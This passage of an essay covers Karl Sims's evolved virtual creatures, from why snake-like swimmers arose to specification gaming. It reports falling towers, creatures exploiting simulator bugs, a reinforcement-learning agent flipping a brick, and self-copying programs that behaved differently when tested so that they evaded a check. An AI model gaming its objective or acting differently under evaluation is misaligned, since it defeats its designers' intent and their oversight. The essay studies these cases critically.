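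Shared mechanics explains the travelling wave and its head-to-tail direction well, but it explains the long, segmented body less well, since a tuna produces a similar wave without one. The selection pressures also differed, because Sims's creatures faced no penalty for using energy. In *Fishes regulate tail-beat kinematics to minimize speed-specific cost of transport*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) compared the movements of real fish with simulated energy optima and concluded that fish adjust their tail beats to use little energy over a given distance.

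### How much depends on the water

Sims's simulated water could also have favored snake-like swimmers more than real water does. It leaves out most of the drag along the body, which helps a long undulating chain. It also leaves out the push a swimmer gets from accelerating the water, which would help a fish with a broad tail.

Alben (2013), in *Optimizing snake locomotion in the plane. I. Computations*, tested how the best movement changes with this kind of imbalance in simulated snakes sliding on flat ground. Alben described the body's bending with 45 numbers and searched from random starting values for the movement that covered the most distance for the least work. When sideways friction was at least about six times forward friction, the best movement was a wave travelling towards the tail. The search had no built-in preference for waves, and at a ratio of 30 the same sine-like motion came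 out best across 20 random starts.

At lower ratios, other movements began to outperform the tailward wave. With sideways friction about three times forward friction, the steepest parts of the wave were already almost at right angles to the direction of travel, so steeper bends could not add any more thrust. The alternatives included a ratcheting motion in which part of the body slips back to push the rest forward. When sideways friction was very low, the best waves ran from tail to head. In *Optimizing snake locomotion in the plane. II. Large transverse friction* (2013), Alben showed that when sideways friction is very high, an ideal snake needs only as much power as it would take to tow it in a straight line. This is the land counterpart of the zigzag sliding along its own track.

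The threshold of six shouldn't be applied to water. Dry friction stays the same at any speed, Alben scored efficiency rather than speed, and sperm swim well by undulating at a drag ratio of about two. But the results show that when a search produces tailward waves, an observer can't tell how much of the result came from the chosen resistance. Sims's resistance was near the end of the scale where such waves do best.

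The simplified water can explain why a snake would be fast, and perhaps why it would outswim a tuna-shaped body, but not why a snake would appear in every such system. Corucci's soft swimmers also lived in water that only resisted motion, and most of them swam by beating tentacles. Sims's own runs produced flippers, paddles and sculling limbs under the same drag rule as the snakes. All of these can also exploit normal drag by turning a surface broadside for the power stroke and edge-on for the return.

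### How much depends on the genetic language

The remaining explanation is that Sims's genotype made snakes easy to evolve, because a row of segments takes little more code than a single segment. This explains features that mechanics does not, such as the row of similar segments, their identical local circuits and the ready availability of rhythmic signals. It explains the paddlers' pairs and rows of matching flippers equally well, since reflecting or repeating a flipper takes just as little code.

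In a travelling wave, unlike a standing one, each joint lags behind the one before it, and copying a circuit doesn't supply that lag. Sims allowed signals to pass between adjacent blocks, but each neuron on the way delayed them by at most a sixtieth of a second. In an eight-segment body that carries one full wave and beats once a second, each joint must lag by an eighth of a second, so simply relaying the signal would be too quick. Some neuron functions, such as smoothing and integration over time, could provide a longer lag, as could feedback from the joint angles. Mutation could introduce any of these parts, but selection for speed had to keep the combinations that worked.

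Undulation probably also suited Sims's evolutionary search because it can work without precise tuning. *Optimized Fish Locomotion using Design-by-Morphing and Bayesian Optimization* (2025) compares eel-like swimming with mackerel-like swimming, in which the fish bends mainly towards the tail, in simulated moving water. Mackerel-like swimming reached a peak efficiency of about 42 per cent, at comparatively low frequencies, while eel-like swimming stayed efficient over a wider range of wavelengths and frequencies. If speed is similarly tolerant of such variation in Sims's cruder simulation of water, a badly tuned snake-like creature would still have moved forward, and mutation could then have improved it in small steps.

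Miconi and Channon's land snake had no oscillators or repeated segments, but nobody knows how many of Sims's snakes depended on them. Finding out would require selecting for speed in water, first with the loops in the genotype graph switched off, and then with the loops restored and the drag along the body raised. If snakes became rare only without the loops, the genetic language would be the main cause, and if they became rare only with the higher drag, the water would be.

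## Cheating creatures, valid solutions and the argument about AI safety

Sims's program bred from whichever creatures scored well, including some that were not good swimmers or walkers. In early runs, some creatures earned high walking scores without taking a step, and others moved through the water at speeds no real body could reach. Sims mentioned the problem only briefly in 1994. Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, gave a fuller account in their 2018 collection of anecdotes.

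### Falling, twitching and popping into the air

Sims first scored land creatures on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion, but the creatures became tall and rigid, and fell over. Some somersaulted as they landed, which carried them further.

Tall creatures could score by falling over. If a thin upright pole of height *h* topples while its foot stays in place, its centre of mass ends up *h*/2 to one side, so its average horizontal speed over ten seconds is *h*/20 per second. The pole needs no joints or controller, and doubling its height doubles its score. Sims fixed this with a settling period at the start of each trial, which let a tower fall before the program began to measure speed.

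Height was also an advantage in the contests where two creatures fought over a cube. Hayles reports that some grew exceptionally tall and fell on the cube before their opponents could reach it. Sims responded by making taller creatures start further back.

The trouble in water came from the physics program. A simulation advances in small steps of time, and Sims at first used the Euler method, which treats each part's speed and acceleration as constant for the length of a step. When a part swings back and forth, this overshoots and adds energy that came from nowhere. For a frictionless spring swinging at angular frequency *ω*, one step of length Δ*t* changes the energy from *E* to

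*E*(1 + *ω*²Δ*t*²)

With steps of a hundredth of a second, a spring that swings once a second gains about 0.4 per cent more energy per step, while one that swings ten times a second gains about 39 per cent. Sims's creatures weren't springs, and the water would have absorbed some of the extra energy, but the formula shows why the error favoured very fast movement. Lehman and colleagues report that some swimmers twitched small body parts quickly and used the extra energy to shoot through the water. The fix was presumably the more accurate method, with an adaptive step size, that Sims used in his published system.

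The jumpers relied on a bug in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air with unrealistic force. Sims fixed this too, though Lehman and colleagues don't explain how. Hayles describes creatures that could move by hitting themselves with their paddles because of a mistake in how the program conserved momentum. This may be the same bug or a related one.

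None of this seems to have shocked Sims, who warned other programmers in 1994 that evolving creatures would inevitably find any energy leak, even one caused by rounding errors. He called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a physics program. His web page links to a video of "bloopers" that he says shows "unexpected methods of cheating".

### The same trouble in later systems

Taylor and Massey knew about Sims's repairs and still had difficulty getting creatures to swim. When they scored creatures by how far their centre of mass had moved, many runs converged on swimmers that gave one push and then drifted to a halt. A creature that pushes once outscores nearly everything in a random first generation, but once its descendants fill the population, there may be no easy series of mutations that leads from one push to a repeated stroke.

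They tried Sims's remedy of giving extra weight to speed late in the trial. It helped, but populations still got stuck on one-push swimmers fairly often. Longer trials might also have helped, but would have taken more computing time. They could never be sure that a creature would keep swimming after the trial ended, however long it was.

Other creatures started folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which moved the centre of mass without any swimming. Taylor and Massey tried different measures, such as the distance travelled by the body part that had moved least. They thought that a careful enough score could rule out every unwanted behaviour, but that writing one would defeat part of the purpose, which was to name a behaviour in general terms and leave the details to the program.

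In Taylor and Massey's physics software, some creatures moved so violently that errors built up and their body parts flew off in all directions. Taylor and Massey stopped any trial in which the software gave too many warnings or the creature had already come apart.

Krčah ran into two loopholes when he evolved virtual creatures to jump, as Lehman and colleagues recount. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally also tall towers that stood still. He then scored each creature by how far its initially lowest block rose above the ground. Some of the new winners were extremely tall and scored almost ten times as well as before. Each was a long, thin pole with a few large blocks at the top. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, swinging the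 foot high into the air.

Lehman and colleagues don't offer a fix for the poles. Sims's jumping score suggests one, since it measured the height of the creature's lowest part. If the program recalculates which part is lowest at every moment, a pole gains nothing by standing on its head.

Nick Cheney's soft robots, some of which galloped or moved like inchworms, exploited a shortcut meant to save computing time. The simulator took longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Creatures evolved to have only a few cells, and their lowest cells could sink into the ground during one step before the simulator detected it. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, and the repeated pushes made the creatures vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Cheney's team raised the minimum size, added damping at the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

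### Where Lehman and colleagues put Sims

Lehman and colleagues gathered their material by asking for anecdotes on mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution. They received about 90 submissions and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection, and the people behind each chosen story became co-authors. The first preprint, in March 2018, had 27 anecdotes. The journal version of 2020 has 32, in four categories:

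- **Misspecified fitness functions:** the score rewarded something other than what the researcher wanted.
- **Unintended debugging:** evolution exploited a fault in the software or hardware.
- **Exceeded experimenter expectations:** the solution was legitimate, and better or stranger than anyone had expected.
- **Convergence with biology:** the result resembled something in nature.

The collection's first example of a misspecified fitness function is Sims's falling creatures, and its first example of unintended debugging is his twitching swimmers and self-striking jumpers. He has no entry in the other two categories. One of these, convergence with biology, includes Cheney's inchworm and galloping robots but not Sims's watersnakes. Anyone who cites the collection as presenting Sims's creatures simply as legitimate creativity therefore leaves out what both of his anecdotes are about.

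The collection does praise his valid swimmers and walkers. Before it turns to the falling towers, the first anecdote describes creatures that could discover walking, swimming and jumping, and calls them "among the most iconic products of digital evolution". At the end of the story about bugs, Lehman and colleagues say that after the repairs the creatures evolved many other interesting methods of locomotion that broke no physical laws. The first preprint called these methods "interesting and unexpected". The journal version drops "and unexpected", which fits the earlier remark that Sims had hoped for snake-like motion on land. That motion wasn't a complete surprise, even though nobody had specified undulation in the score.

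The categories are less firm than they look. In one anecdote, a search for lens designs produced a lens more than 20 metres thick. The first preprint lists this under bugs in simulators, and the journal version lists it under misspecified fitness functions. In another, researchers disabled a robot's gripper so that it could only push a box around, but the search found a way to strike the box so that the gripper was forced open and closed on it. The first preprint describes this as "exceeding experimenters' expectations", while the journal version describes the same behaviour as "undermining the experimenters' intent".

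### From block creatures to AI safety

AI safety researchers call what the falling towers did specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Victoria Krakovna had already begun a public list of cases, which she introduced in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She wrote there that the term is somewhat vague but refers to clear hacks rather than solutions that are just not very good.

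*Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of that list, has three entries on Sims's creatures, for falling, twitching and "clapping" body parts together. All three give his 1994 paper as the original source. That paper mentions falling over and warns about energy leaks in general, but it doesn't mention the twitching or the colliding corners. Those details come from the account published in 2018, which the list cites as its immediate source.

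The story of the falling creatures spread most widely. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018) used it as its first example from the list, describing an algorithm that "merely spawned very tall creatures". Neither this summary nor the list's own entry mentions that Sims fixed the problem, or that creatures then evolved to walk. The list collects only failures, so it couldn't include the watersnakes. A reader who knows Sims's work only from such lists wouldn't know that it also produced good swimmers.

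The list does add to what Sims's experiment could show alone, because two of its other entries repeat tricks from the block creatures under a different kind of search. Both use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In a 2018 experiment by Ha, a program that could alter its own simulated body grew extremely long legs and reached the goal by falling forward. In a 2017 experiment by Popov and colleagues, a program was supposed to stack one toy brick on another, and its reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. It learned to flip the brick over, which is almost what Krčah's poles did. When unrelated methods arrive at the same trick, the most likely cause is the score they have in common.

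The safety argument based on such cases is roughly that designers can't write down everything they want, so they write a score to stand in for it, and the optimiser (any procedure that searches for high scores) is guided only by that score. If an unwanted behaviour scores well and is easier to find than the wanted one, the search will tend to find it first, and the designer often can't predict which behaviour that will be. A falling block creature does no harm, but the same mistake could be serious in a system that acts in the world.

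Sims's experiment supports every step of the argument except the last. A tower needs one long block, while a walker needs several joints moving in the right order, so a random first generation is far more likely to contain something like a tower. Lehman and colleagues say more generally that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task. They connect their misspecified fitness functions directly to the AI safety concern about rewards that look sensible on the surface. The last step, about stakes, depends on what a system can do and what it controls, and the experiment provides no evidence about that.

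### What makes a solution valid

The same program, with the same mutations and a score for speed, produced both the falling towers and the walkers, without marking either as a cheat. Sims could tell them apart because he watched them and knew what he had meant by walking. Hayles observes that a designer's intentions are only implicit in the fitness function at first, and become explicit when he steps in to forbid a result.

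A robot in the same collection shows how much depends on those intentions. Researchers wanted a six-legged robot to have many gaits to fall back on if it was damaged, so they searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the robot could not walk without any foot touching the ground. The search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Both this robot and Krčah's pole satisfied their literal instructions by turning upside down. Lehman and colleagues count the robot as a valid surprise and the pole as a cheat, which seems right, because the researchers wanted ways to move without using the feet and Krčah wanted a jump.

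The same behaviour can be judged a cheat in one project and a valid solution in another. Ray's derivative of Sims's system had the same instability that made Taylor and Massey's creatures explode. Taylor and Massey had written code to discard such creatures, but Ray, who chose creatures by eye for their beauty, deliberately bred some whose parts flew apart, as long as they came back together.

It also matters whether the loophole is in the score or in the simulated world. A real tower would fall over just as Sims's did, so building one would not have exposed the mistake in the score. The twitching swimmers did travel fast through the simulated water, as Sims had asked, but a robot built to the same design would have been far slower. Testing a design in reality therefore reveals a flaw in the simulation but may well miss one in the score. The list calls both cases specification gaming, which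 hides this difference.

Sims's water hardly resists a body that slides along its own track, which probably made the watersnakes faster, much as the Euler method made the twitchers faster. Sims fixed the Euler error but kept the simplified water. He had a good reason, since eels do swim by passing waves along their bodies, and no animal can draw energy from an arithmetic error. But using a simplified world well and exploiting its flaws differ partly in degree, so a person has to decide where one becomes the other.

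### Two readings of the same runs

On the hopeful reading, Sims's work shows that an optimiser can find good solutions nobody designed. He supplied blocks, joints, circuits and a score for speed, and evolution produced flippers, sculling limbs and long undulating bodies. Lehman and colleagues define creativity as producing something both original and effective, and the swimmers meet that standard.

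The falling towers do too, in a sense, since they were original and very effective at raising the score. The order of events supports the less hopeful reading. On land, the towers came first, and the walkers that Sims presented evolved only after he had closed the loophole. The good results therefore came from both the optimiser and a person who inspected the winners, decided that something was wrong and changed the rules.

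I think the second reading fits the history better, though only up to a point. Taylor and Massey found that simple scores sometimes produced proper swimmers anyway. The repairs were also fairly easy: a settling period, a better way of calculating motion and a corrected collision rule. Sims had to rule out a few ways of scoring well without walking, but he never had to specify how a creature should walk.

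The repairs were easy partly because anyone watching the video could see the cheating, such as a tower falling over. Another story in the collection shows how inspection can fail. Charles Ofria, a researcher who works with self-copying computer programs, wanted to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he measured the new program's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the program if it was faster than its parent. The rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved not to copy themselves when given the inputs used in the test.

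Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. Certain tasks sped up the programs' copying, and the programs evolved to perform them only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck and copied faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

None of these programs or creatures intended to deceive anyone. Selection kept the variants that survived the test, just as it kept the blocks that fell furthest, and "cheating" describes how the result looks to the person who wrote the rules. For the argument about AI safety, the anecdotes show that a test can fail even when nothing is trying to defeat it, but they can't show that an AI system would knowingly work against its designers.

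### How common is it?

Lehman and colleagues conclude that the number and variety of their stories suggest that surprise is common in digital evolution. Their method can't establish this, because they asked for surprising stories, received about 90 and published the best, so uneventful experiments were left out. Nobody knows how many runs were behind the 90 submissions, or what share of those runs ended in an exploit.

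The ordinary literature is biased in the other direction. It makes exploits look rarer than they are, because researchers usually publish the final version of an experiment and leave out the failed attempts. Sims's own paper, for example, has only one sentence on falling over and nothing on twitching. Lehman and colleagues also say that a mismatch between the intended and the actual score is "likely the most common way" digital evolution surprises its practitioners. Even if that is true, exploits could make up a large share of the surprises and still be rare.

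The anecdotes are strong evidence for a narrower claim. A single falling tower proves that a sensible-looking measure of speed can reward something other than walking, and the repeated cases in other systems show that the problem wasn't specific to Sims's code. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look for loopholes as an adversary would and to watch regularly what their simulated creatures are doing. They also suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised. A better measure would be to run a fixed set of tasks many times each, without repairing anything, and count the runs that end in a solution the designer rejects.
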